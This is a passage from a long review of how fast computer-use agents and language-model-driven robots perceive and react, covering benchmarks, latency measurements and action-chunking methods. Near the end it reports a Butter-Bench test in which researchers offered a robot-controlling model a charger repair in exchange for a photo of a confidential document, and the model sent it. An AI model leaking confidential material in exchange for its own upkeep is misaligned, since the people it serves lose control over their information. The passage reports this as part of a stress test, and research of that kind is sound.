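| Looking up similar tasks | 3.1% | – |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Clicking and typing | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The delay in each turn comes from the models. Taking a screenshot requires almost no time, so capturing it faster would hardly shorten the turn. Each turn also adds to the history that the model has to process, so late turns could take three times as long as early ones. One agent took 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

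Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the steps each OSWorld task requires. The leading agents they compared took 2.7 to 4.3 times that many. They also marked which actions a person could safely take from the same screenshot. An agent that grouped its actions this way would make fewer model calls but would have a longer control horizon.

The models in that study date from 2025. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, on ten OSWorld tasks. The time from capturing a screenshot to sending the resulting click or keystroke averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. This average comes from one model on one virtual machine, though other researchers now cite it as OSWorld's. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) put the whole interval between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds,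 but one model it tested, Grok-4, needed 80 to 180 seconds per call. Together, these measurements support only a rough estimate of several seconds.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld use fixed pauses of 0 to 10 seconds after an action. If the pause is too short, the screenshot can show a half-drawn page. If it is too long, it wastes time and the agent may miss a brief message. In the paper's own runs, an ordinary agent took 666 seconds per task, including 197 seconds outside model calls.

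These delays add up on long tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld, and most require moving information between at least two applications or services. At Xu's average delay, the gaps between looking and acting would total about 27 minutes over 250 steps.

### Four events in one click

A long delay doesn't always make a click fail, and two clicks with the same delay can fail for different reasons. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) therefore divides a turn by four events: the environment changes, an observation becomes available, the agent commits to an action it can no longer alter, and the application receives that action. A response can go wrong in four ways, depending on the order of these events.

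| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Observing while the model generates |
| Stale | The agent acts on an old observation although a newer one is available | Letting new observations alter the pending action |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it but wrong when it arrives | Delivering the action faster |
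| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Deciding sooner |

In two trials, the agent's click on a disappearing notification arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation it was based on, and both clicks failed. In one trial, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click. In the other, it vanished after the agent's latest observation but before the agent committed. A more recent observation could have prevented only the second failure.

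Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a test bed of five tasks that each change in a different way. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, hit a drifting balloon, type a code that expires, press a button that a banner pushes down the page, or follow a trading signal that reverses. Each task runs under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the agent decides, whereas in Live it continues. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing observations as in Live, on the same schedule, but a response that was right at the start still counts as correct.

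An agent that is confused by a changing picture would do badly in both Replay and Live, but one that fails only because the task changes while it is responding would do badly only in Live. One agent, which used separate models to plan and to locate targets, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live trials, so most of its failures came from changes in the task while it was responding.

Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, failed some live tasks because it responded too late and others because the screen had changed before it acted. It clicked the notification every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4. Its success rate with the balloon and the trading signal also fell from 100% to 0%, although its actions arrived before the deadline. The balloon drifted at 16 pixels a second, so it moved about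 85 pixels in 5.3 seconds, and the click landed where it had been.

In their most informative experiment, Chen and Wang changed only the source of the click's position, keeping the model call, the time the agent committed to the click and the time the click arrived the same. When the position came from the first screenshot, the agent missed every balloon moving at 4, 8 or 16 pixels a second. When it came from the latest observation before commitment, the agent hit them all, without a new model call or a faster response.

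### Why thinking again can make things worse

An obvious remedy for an outdated screenshot is to take a new one and run the model again. Chen and Wang compared this with keeping the original action and with updating only the outdated part. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's successes in 100 trials.

| What changes | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
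| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays put | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code is replaced once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

At 2 pixels a second, the agent's original click would have hit the balloon, but the agent restarted and the replacement click missed. The rule $d = vL$ explains why a restart gains so little. The new click is based on a newer screenshot, but it needs another full model call, and the balloon keeps drifting during that call. A restart can therefore improve the aim only if the second call is quicker than the first. Here the second call was evidently slower, since restarting more than doubled the response time. Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same, because a late answer was still correct.

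Updating took about a millisecond. The model didn't have to decide again to click the balloon, because a small routine filled in the balloon's position at the last moment. A person reaching for a cup that someone nudges similarly corrects the path of their hand without deciding again to pick up the cup. Updating can't help when the action itself is wrong, as when the trading signal changes from "buy" to "sell". The model then has to make a new decision.

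Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, combines these options. It continues to observe while the model generates, then keeps the pending action, updates it or starts again. When both systems used the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% lower than that of Agent S3, an existing scaffold. When the agent had 8 seconds to respond, Chronotope always succeeded and Agent S3 never did. Most of the speedup came from having the model write less, and moving the controller onto the graphics chip contributed little.

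The jump from 0% to 100% establishes a mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it matters in ordinary software. Chen and Wang designed the five tasks so that a particular part of the response would expire, and tested local models on a single machine. More importantly, each update routine was written for its task, to look for a target such as a balloon or a four-digit code. A general-purpose agent can't know in advance what to look for in every application. Chen and Wang suggest that another model could work out what to refresh, but acknowledge that calling it repeatedly would bring back some of the delay.

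### Seeing what happens between turns

Updating the target doesn't help an agent that never saw the relevant event. Li and Shi's Agent-Computer Observation Interface addresses this by capturing the screen and audio between turns, with no change to the model. It samples the screen about three times a second, keeps up to five frames in which something has changed, transcribes speech, and has the model briefly describe whatever is new. These descriptions stay in the context after the scaffold drops the images.

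In one task, the agent had to count the reviews that contained the word "excellent" on a page that showed one review at a time and changed it every few seconds, so a single screenshot was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note about each review it saw, and by the third turn it had seen enough to answer correctly.

That task belongs to Li and Shi's DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks involving things like videos, phone calls, live dashboards and vanishing messages. With the interface, nearly all the models improved by 17 to 48 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21% to 69%. The exception was the newer Gemini 3 Flash, whose rise from 36% to 45% could have been chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Li and Shi added the parts one by one:

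| What the model receives | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One screenshot per turn | 38 |
| Also a structured record of earlier turns and a list of page elements | 57 |
| Also frames from between turns | 58 |
| Also transcribed speech | 64 |
| Also its own descriptions of what changed | 82 |

The extra frames alone let the model solve one more task. How the software chose them made no measurable difference, since five methods, including random choice, all scored between 56% and 58%. The written descriptions let the model solve 18 more tasks. When Li and Shi had the model write the descriptions but then deleted them, it solved 74, so about half the benefit seems to come from writing the descriptions and half from keeping them. This split is uncertain because it relies on single runs of 100 tasks, and repeats of the full version scored 82, 78 and 76.

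The structured record, which carried no new perception, added 19 tasks, slightly more than the descriptions. Its most useful part was the list of page elements, which tells the agent what it can click. Su and colleagues later reran the interface without this list, using a different model, on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no hearing. The agent solved 37.4% of them, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary loop. This doesn't refute the headline gains, because Li and Shi found that the parts help different models to different degrees. But it suggests that much of the gain came from the element list and hearing, and less from watching the screen.

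In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on events that happen between screenshots. Their DynamicGUIBench has 149 tasks in ten desktop applications. In some tasks, a dialog suddenly interrupts the work or a list reorders itself. Others depend on an earlier selection that is no longer on the screen, or on a cue in a video or subtitle. In one task, a prompt reports a cache error and the agent should refresh the page. Agents that missed the prompt repeatedly clicked "Login", much like observers in a change blindness experiment who never find the difference.

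Their own agent, DynamicUI, takes a recording of the whole interaction. It groups similar frames, has a model describe a typical frame from each group, and selects the ones most relevant to the task. This is compatible with Li and Shi's finding that selection hardly matters, because any five frames cover an interval of a few seconds reasonably well, whereas a recording of a whole task contains far too many frames to pass on.

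### Letting the screen set the pace

With Li and Shi's interface, new frames reach the model only at its next turn, so they can't affect the action it is working on. Su and colleagues' NightWatch can stop that action. It adds a small model of 0.8 billion parameters that checks the screen against fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target is still there and whether the page has finished loading. When the confidence in an answer is high enough, the scaffold interrupts the main model's reasoning, discards a click whose target has gone, or ends the pause as soon as the screen has settled.

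In a colour-matching game, an agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches changed places during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange swatch, and the agent's next click solved the task.

Su and colleagues also estimated how often an ordinary agent acts on an outdated view of the screen. On 100 OSWorld tasks with a large model, 17.4% of steps carried out an action that was no longer valid because the screen had changed since the agent looked. That is high for a benchmark with mostly static screens, though the estimate relies on an automatic judgement of which changes matter. NightWatch reduced the rate to 8.3% and cut the time outside model calls by a third. The success rate went from 66.3% to 68.0%, well within the variation between runs. Most of the invalid actions apparently did no lasting harm because the agent could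 look again and repeat them.

The gain was larger but still uncertain on screens that change by themselves. On the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks without sound, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the large model and stayed at 34.7% with a smaller one. Removing the ability to interrupt reduced the large model's score to 30.6%. Interrupting restarts the model, and restarting worked badly with the drifting balloon. The two results are compatible if most interruptions concern lasting changes, such as an alarm that stays red until someone acknowledges it. Su and colleagues concede that NightWatch does not help when the screen changes faster than the model can respond.

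### Blind spots on a still screen

Agents also misperceive interfaces that aren't changing. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents and traced 88 to observation defects. From their averages, about 35 of these involved targets or results that did not exist, in about 39 the agent had the right intention but applied it to the wrong place, and in about 14 the agent lacked information it needed. One agent tried to tap item 70 on a screen with 66 items. Another always told its model that the screen measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, regardless of the actual size.

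Shao and colleagues counted timing errors separately, as feedback defects. In about 11 of the 335 defects, a tool reported success before the screen had caught up. This count doesn't measure how often timing matters in use, because the researchers counted software faults rather than failed runs. They started from problems that people had reported and then searched the other agents for the same mistakes. People are also less likely to report a missed notification than a crash.

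Some of the failures are textbook problems of reafference. One agent kept a small status window on top of the desktop, and its click on "Send" landed on that window. Another pressed Escape to close a dialog, but nothing marked the key press as the agent's own, so its keyboard monitor took it for the user's signal to stop and ended the run. In a third case, taking a screenshot closed the drop-down menu that the agent had just opened. The agent saw a closed menu and opened it again, indefinitely, without discovering from the repetition that its screenshots were closing the menu.

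### Scrolling, hovering and dragging

A graphical interface has many sensorimotor contingencies. Scrolling down moves the text up by a fixed amount, hovering over an icon shows its label, and a dragged picture follows the pointer and may snap into line with its neighbours. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, these contingencies belong to the sensorimotor environment that the interface offers to any person or program with a mouse.

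People experience these contingencies continuously. Someone dragging a slider watches the value change and lets go when it is right. A computer-use agent usually issues the drag as one command, with a start and an end point, and sees the slider only after the movement ends. On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, a half-second drag spans 30 frames, and the agent sees none of the intermediate ones.

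While nothing else is changing, the agent loses little by this except time. The slider's value depends only on its position, so the agent can drag, look, and drag again until the value is right. Each correction takes several seconds, but none comes too late. Agents evidently manage this kind of control well enough to complete many desktop tasks. Their failures often come from a lack of mastery, which a faster loop would not fix. For example, SeeAct, a web agent, was looking for a table column outside the view. It could have scrolled sideways to reveal the column, but it repeatedly concluded that the column did not exist and gave up.

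Scaffolds can also alter the contingencies without informing the model. In the agent autoMate, the software replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with one of 500. Much as a person adapts to new glasses, a model with practical mastery would detect from the next screenshot that the page had moved too far and request a smaller scroll.

Sparse sampling slows the agent down, and when the screen also changes by itself, it makes the effects of the agent's actions harder to identify. The difference between two screenshots combines the effect of an action with everything else that happened in between. Over a tenth of a second, the agent's own effect would usually dominate, but over six seconds a page can finish loading, a message can arrive and an advertisement can push the text down. Van de Kamp and colleagues thought that acting and then waiting helps people separate their own effects from other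 changes, but this works only if the wait is short enough for little else to happen.

A computer-use agent therefore has a closed loop, but its mastery is partial, because it knows where its actions end up better than how their effects unfold. It can observe a spreadsheet in time to act on it, but not a message that soon disappears. It also controls less of the exchange than a coding agent does, because a fixed pause set by the scaffold usually determines when it looks again. NightWatch bases the timing on screen events instead, but engineers wrote its questions and set its thresholds, so the main model still doesn't choose what should interrupt it.

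### Whether faster capture would be enough

More frequent screenshots would not help much by themselves. In Li and Shi's tests, extra frames helped Claude complete only one more task in a hundred unless it described them in words, and they lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 12 points. Li and Shi traced the drop to the number of images, which made the model aim its actions less accurately regardless of what the images showed.

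Continuous hearing gave a similar result. On 12 tasks that involve speech, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, which receives live audio along with screenshots, solved 2 by itself and 11 when it also had the list of page elements. The model was built for conversation, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. It could evidently hear what it needed, but it lacked a reliable way to turn what it heard into clicks.

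In Chen and Wang's update experiment, an agent can revise a pending click, so it no longer depends on a screenshot taken before it began reasoning. This removes blocking, which changes how the loop works and not just its speed. The loop is still discrete and delayed, so whether the agent can keep up depends on how fast the screen changes.

Faster capture and revision make a difference of degree, but that difference can decide whether an agent succeeds. An agent that looks and corrects 20 times a second could steer a drag while it is under way, which an agent that looks every five seconds can't do. Today's agents can already handle a page that takes ten seconds to load. But an agent can't hit a balloon drifting at 4 pixels a second if it takes five seconds to act and can't revise its click, however many screenshots it collects.

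## Language models in control of robots

A computer-use agent that misses a button can usually take another screenshot and click again, but a robot arm that closes its gripper too late may already have knocked over the cup. Engineers have put language models into robots in two ways. In the first, the model chooses among ready-made skills, such as driving forward 20 centimetres, and reads a report after each one. In the second, a vision-language-action model produces the motor commands itself.

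### Choosing among ready-made skills

Google's SayCan (2022), a well-known early planner, chose a robot's actions from a library of trained skills, each with a short description in words. A language model estimated how well each description fitted as the next step towards the user's request, and a separate network estimated how likely the skill was to work in the robot's current situation. The system multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest product. The language model received no report on whether the skill had worked. Inner Monologue, which Google researchers published the same year, added such reports as text, so the model could try again after a failed grasp.

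*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as planners for a small wheeled robot. Each model worked in a ReAct-style loop, with commands for driving, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map and messaging people. The tasks were stages in delivering butter to someone, such as finding the right package and waiting until the person had taken it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs. Three people who didn't know the building averaged 95% using the same commands.

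The robot took a picture every second while it moved, but the model received these pictures only after the movement ended. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45 degrees to the right to get a better view of a bag and concluded that it had overshot. It then turned left 90 degrees twice and gave up because it was lost. No model noticed in any run when the person had moved away from the place marked on the map. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the butter, before anyone could have taken it.

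The human operators also worked in turns, so turn-taking alone can't explain these failures. Slowness can't explain them either, since the models finished their successful runs faster than the people did. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A language model can also write the program that controls the robot. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected a laptop to a four-legged robot, read its sensors, steered it and detected a beach ball. On the four tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees had both completed in 2025, the model took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team. But its program for fetching the ball failed. The robot got behind the ball but knocked it towards the starting point with too little control. People using a hand controller had learned to nudge the ball back by watching how far it strayed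 after each push and adjusting the next one.

Once such a program is running, it can react without waiting for the language model. The missing part was a good rule for correcting the robot's pushes, which a researcher with more robotics experience managed to write.

### From camera images to motor commands

Google trained RT-2 (2023), a model that handles images and text, to write motor commands as strings of tokens, the same way it writes text. Software then converted the tokens into arm movements. Many newer models, including those in Physical Intelligence's π series and NVIDIA's GR00T series, use a language model to process camera images and instructions, and a smaller network, the action expert, to generate the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in a few passes into a sequence of commands. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot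 model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, combines a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with an 860-million-parameter action expert.

Some developers also run the parts at different speeds. Google's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 each have a large, slow component for planning and a small, fast one for movement. The robot maker Figure has published the rates for a similar design. *Helix* (2025) gives the rates of the upper two layers, and *Introducing Helix 02* adds the rate of a third layer beneath them.

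| Layer | What it does | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 (7 billion parameters) | Interprets images and instructions | 7–9 | 110–140 ms |
| System 1 (80 million in the first version) | Sets target positions for the body | 200 | 5 ms |
| System 0 (10 million) | Keeps balance and drives the joints | 1,000 | 1 ms |

System 2 is the language model. It sends System 1 a list of numbers, not words, that summarizes what the robot should be doing. System 1 reads the latest list together with the latest images and joint positions, and issues between 22 and 29 commands for each update from System 2. System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the movement of the body, not images.

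The fast coupling therefore occurs in Systems 1 and 0. If a bag slips in the robot's hand, System 1 can adjust the grip before the language model, System 2, has processed a new image. The language model is still part of the loop because it keeps reading new images and influencing System 1, but it runs about 25 times more slowly than System 1. Figure accounts for this delay in training by giving System 2 slightly older input than System 1.

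These descriptions are Figure's own. The company published a four-minute video of the robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the company did not give error rates or say how many attempts the footage took.

### Why a chunk runs partly without feedback

Most vision-language-action models predict an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the robot begins to execute before the next prediction takes over. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write a chunk as

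$$\mathbf{A}_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

where $H$ is the number of actions predicted from the observation at step $t$. The robot executes the first $s$ of them before it switches to a new chunk. For Physical Intelligence's π0.5, $H$ is 50 and each action lasts 20 milliseconds, so a chunk covers one second. With $s = 25$, the robot uses half of it.

Predicting actions in chunks lets a slow model run once for many actions. It also keeps the movement consistent. The human demonstrations used for training may show people reaching both over an obstacle and under it, and a model that chose afresh at every step might switch back and forth between the two.

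The price is that all 25 actions depend on one set of images. If the model takes $d$ steps to compute a chunk, the average age of the images behind an action is

$$\frac{s-1}{2} + d$$

steps. With $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, that is 18 steps, or 360 milliseconds. During this time the arm has no response to anything the cameras show. It does still have feedback about itself, because Black and colleagues' robots use position control, in which each joint has a controller that corrects its own position. A chunk thus runs open-loop with respect to the scene and closed-loop with respect to the arm. Craik thought that people control their movements similarly, in short stretches that they plan in advance.

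### Computing the next chunk while the current one runs

The simplest way to run a chunked model is to stop the arm while the model computes, which causes visible pauses. Letting the arm continue and switching to the new chunk when it is ready removes the pauses but can produce a jolt, since the old chunk may have been moving the arm over an obstacle and the new one may move it under.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

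1. While the arm executes the current chunk, the model starts on the next one from the latest images.
2. The software estimates from recent delays how many steps, $d$, the computation will take. The arm will have executed the old chunk's next $d$ actions by then, so the new chunk has to begin with them.
3. At each refinement pass, the software pushes the new chunk towards the old one, strongly for these first $d$ actions and more weakly for later ones.
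4. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to it and skips the part that has already passed.

The strength of the push on action $i$, counting from 0, is

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

With the values above, the first six actions have a weight of 1, the seventh 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19, and those from the twenty-sixth on 0. The model can therefore respond to new images in the later part of the chunk but can't change the actions the arm is about to take.

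Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Robots using real-time chunking completed the tasks as quickly with the delays as without them, whereas robots that paused between chunks slowed steadily as the delay grew. A third method, which averaged overlapping chunks, made the arms shake so much that it triggered their safety stop.

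These results mostly concern smoothness and speed, because little in the tasks moves by itself. If someone nudged the matchbox just after the robot had taken its pictures, the next pictures would come up to half a second later, and the model would need another tenth of a second to process them. So the arm would respond after about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 0.7 if it paused between chunks. Smooth movement is therefore poor evidence of coupling. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) also separates smoothness from reaction speed. It counts a robot as running in real time if an action is always available, however slowly those actions react to new events.

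### Successors and their limits

Real-time chunking requires extra computation at every refinement pass. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by training the model to continue from actions that are already fixed, and outperformed the original in simulation at delays of two steps or more. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lets the later part of the old chunk guide training. One version solved nearly as many simulated tasks as the stricter method (80.9% versus 81.5%), and another made movement at long delays about 10% less jerky.

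*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four remedies for outdated images on 40 simulated tasks, using the small model SmolVLA. The table gives approximate success rates with current images and with images 20 control steps old.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk when ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
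| Training to continue from fixed actions | 57% | 33% |
| Predicting the robot's own future position | 57–61% | 56% |
| Small corrector running at every step | 70% | 58% |

The objects in these tasks stay still unless the robot moves them, so an old picture is misleading mainly because the robot's own arm has moved since. VLASH, one of the more robust methods, uses the commands already issued to predict where the arm will be when the new chunk starts. This is close to von Holst and Mittelstaedt's use of a command copy, applied to the body's position. But Agouzoul gave VLASH the arm's true future position in this test, so 56% is the most it could be expected to achieve in practice.

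The small corrector, A2C2, adjusts each action based on the latest images and leaves the large model unchanged. It did best in a set of fast simulated physics tasks. With a delay of eight steps, it still solved over 90% of them, while simple switching solved under 40%. This result supports Figure's approach of using a small network for quick corrections.

A robot's delay depends partly on where its model runs. Agouzoul's estimates for one model range from 3 milliseconds on a powerful local chip to 273 milliseconds on a distant server over a mobile network. *RAVEL* (2026) measured a delay of 371 milliseconds for DynamicVLA, a model built to handle moving objects, whose developers had reported 226 milliseconds on a different chip. The longer delay probably contributed to the lower success rates in *RAVEL*.

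### When objects move

Weak coupling should hurt performance when a target moves while the model is computing. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved the objects in four simulated tasks along closed paths at constant speed and added delays of up to 250 milliseconds. The robot normally executed five actions per chunk, at 20 actions a second, and paused while the model computed. With π0.5, a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points when the target was nearly still. When the target moved at 10 centimetres a second, a 100-millisecond delay reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% for placing a bowl on a moving plate, and from 86.5% to 74.0% for picking up a moving bowl.

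The rule $d = vL$ from the cursor example accounts for much of this difference. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, and the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. Dropping a package into a moving basket tolerates much larger errors, but the pauses lowered the arm's average speed by 34%, so it fell behind the basket. When the arm kept moving during a 200-millisecond computation, success with the basket rose from 48.5% to 81.5%.

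Recomputing actions more often can matter more than having no delay. A model that takes one 50-millisecond step to compute its actions and immediately starts again acts on images that are one step old on average. A model with no delay that executes five actions per chunk acts on images that are two steps old on average. Accordingly, π0.5 placed the bowl better with a 50-millisecond delay and constant recomputation than with no delay and five-action chunks.

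Continuous movement also has a drawback. At a delay of 250 milliseconds, it reduced success in dropping the package into a nearly still basket from 93% to 76%, because the robot always used the later part of each chunk. Pausing reduced success by only two points. When nothing else is moving, pausing has an advantage because the scene stays the same while the robot computes its next actions.

Wen and colleagues repeated some tests with a real arm and another model, MolmoAct2, making five attempts per setting. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres a second, the arm grasped it three times with a delay of 267 milliseconds and never with a delay of 467 milliseconds. With the shorter delay and a bowl moving at 5 centimetres a second, the arm dropped the bag into the bowl twice when it paused and all five times when it recomputed constantly. Five attempts are too few to estimate exact rates, but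 the direction agrees with the simulations.

Delay was only part of the problem. Even with no delay, π0.5 failed in more than half of its attempts on every task when the target moved at 20 centimetres a second. It had learned from demonstrations with still objects, and its hand approached at nearly the same speed however fast the target moved. Faster computation can't make up for a skill missing from the training. The targets also moved predictably, so the tests are weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a sudden push. Black and colleagues tested something closer to a sudden push in simulation by adding random noise to every action, and found that real-time chunking always did better when the robot executed fewer actions per chunk.

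### Whether the language model is part of what is coupled

On one reading, the robot as a whole is coupled to its surroundings, and the language model is one of its parts. On the other, the language model only instructs a controller that is coupled, much as a taxi passenger tells the driver where to go and sees the streets go by but does not steer.

A slow language model could still form one coupled agent with the robot it controls, since people also combine slow and fast processes. Human reflexes correct a joint's angle before any deliberate choice could take effect. When someone carrying a full tray stumbles, these reflexes begin without a decision, yet nobody concludes that the person who decided to carry the tray was merely instructing a body. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) add in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that people predict the sensory effects of their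 movements partly because external feedback arrives too slowly for real-time control.

The comparison works only if the slow part also shapes how the fast part responds, as it does in people. In the 1950s, the physiologist P. H. Hammond found that telling people to resist or let go changed how quickly and strongly their arm muscles reacted to a sudden pull, although the reaction came too early to be an ordinary voluntary response. The earliest, purely spinal part of such reactions changes much less. Figure's robot has a similar arrangement, since System 2's output continually alters how System 1 responds to images, while System 0 senses only the robot's own body.

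Whether a language model is coupled to its surroundings, by Beer's definition, depends on the robot. It is coupled if a change in the scene alters the model's state, and this in turn alters the robot's movement, while the movement is still under way. π0.5 meets this test. Its language-model component processes new images before each chunk of actions, so moving a cup that the arm is reaching for changes the component's computation and then the arm's path, within about half a second. The language model, as modified by training on robot data, is therefore part of the controller. Helix also meets the test, with its language model updating several times a second.

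In Butter-Bench, a movement command runs to its end before the model sees what happened. The navigation software avoids obstacles on the way without the model's involvement, so during the movement the model is like the taxi passenger. The model is still coupled to the delivery as a whole, since seeing an empty desk could change its next command, just as the team on Earth was coupled to the rover's route but not to its wheels. Both readings can therefore be true of one robot at different timescales, and they conflict only if someone claims that a single timescale decides the matter.

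### How robots meet the four conditions

All these robots use closed-loop control, and the layered ones run several loops at once. While a robot carries out a chunk of actions, it can go up to half a second without using new camera images, but it continues to adjust its movements using feedback from its joints.

Vision-language-action models have a better claim to mastery in O'Regan and Noë's sense than agents that work through text or screenshots. They show that they know how to move a hand towards a bowl by moving it, and they need not be able to state how. But this knowledge is narrow. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in roughly 97% of attempts on the original layouts, but in only 52% when a nearly still basket started from new positions. People who had learned unfamiliar symbols in one part of the visual field similarly failed when the symbols were moved half a degree. The planners in Butter-Bench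 had even less practical mastery. One model tried to drive down a staircase before the researchers told it that it had wheels.

Of the three kinds of agent, robots come closest to timely and ongoing contact with their environment. When a humanoid adjusts its balance a thousand times a second, the gaps between adjustments are too short to affect its standing. Whether a robot responds in time to grasp an object depends on how fast the object moves. None of these systems meets the strict standard of influence at every moment.

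Robots controlled by language models are weakest at self-regulation. Helix estimates how much of its task it has completed and can end one behaviour and start another on that basis, so it partly controls when an engagement ends. Engineers choose the update rates and the number of actions per chunk, and users set the goals. Kadambi and colleagues argue that models of this kind lack internal embodiment, meaning that they don't monitor and regulate their own bodily state. A robot does have a state to maintain, because its battery runs down. Sharrock and colleagues told a model that its charger was broken and offered to repair it in return for a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but it may not have understood that the document was confidential, so the result doesn't show that the battery mattered to it.

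## Whether models know what their actions will change

An agent with practical mastery of its sensorimotor contingencies should rarely be surprised by the effects of its own actions. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that had to create a folder for bookmarks. The agent pressed Ctrl+Shift+B because it was wrong about what the shortcut does. The shortcut only shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar.

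Researchers can test whether a model knows what its actions will change by having it predict an action's effects, identify afterwards what changed, and separate its own effects from changes with another cause. If $o_t$ is the observation before an action $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ the one after it, the first test requires predicting $o_{t+1}$ from $(o_t, a_t)$, and the second requires comparing $o_t$ with $o_{t+1}$. The third is harder because it requires comparing $o_{t+1}$ with what the model would have observed if it had done nothing.

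### Predicting the next observation

Engineers call a system that makes such predictions a world model. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for learned models that predict how an interface will behave and help an agent plan or train, which excludes recorded data and hand-built simulators.

A language model can serve as a world model by reading a command and writing what the terminal, web page or game would return. This can work very well in familiar environments, as with the system that predicted software test results with over 98% precision, but it works less well in general. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites three recent studies in which pretrained models, without further training, were not yet faithful or consistent substitutes for real environments. Errors also build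 up over several steps, so a model that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time gets three in a row right only about 73% of the time.

Image generators can predict screens directly. The Hunyuan AI Data Team (2026), in *AutoGUIWorld*, used one to produce practice material for computer-use agents without running any of the software shown:

1. The system picks an operating system, a visual style and a set of open windows, and the image generator draws the starting screen.
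2. A planner writes a task that fits this screen, a list of clicks and keystrokes, and a description of what each one should change.
3. At each step, another model turns the description into a drawing instruction, and the image generator edits the current screenshot to match. The edited picture is the starting point for the next step.
4. Other software finds the coordinates of each click, and a quality check removes faulty steps.

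Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the resulting 79,266 examples raised its average score on OSWorld from 33.0% to 40.8%, and its success rate on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, from 14.0% to 32.2%. The predicted screens were evidently close enough to real ones to be useful for training.

A predicted screenshot can look plausible and still be wrong, for example if opening a dialog changes the document behind it or editing one field of a form changes the others. Screenshots also omit much of the computer's state, such as the contents of files. The Hunyuan team did not model files, and only required each predicted screenshot to match what a real system would probably show after the same history.

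The planner supplied the intended effects of the actions and the image generator only drew them, so the gains do not show that a single model can predict what its actions will change. The planner also fixed the whole list of actions before the generator drew the first step. An agent trained on these runs therefore mostly sees actions that work as the planner intended, and presumably learns little about clicks that fail.

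### Noticing what did change

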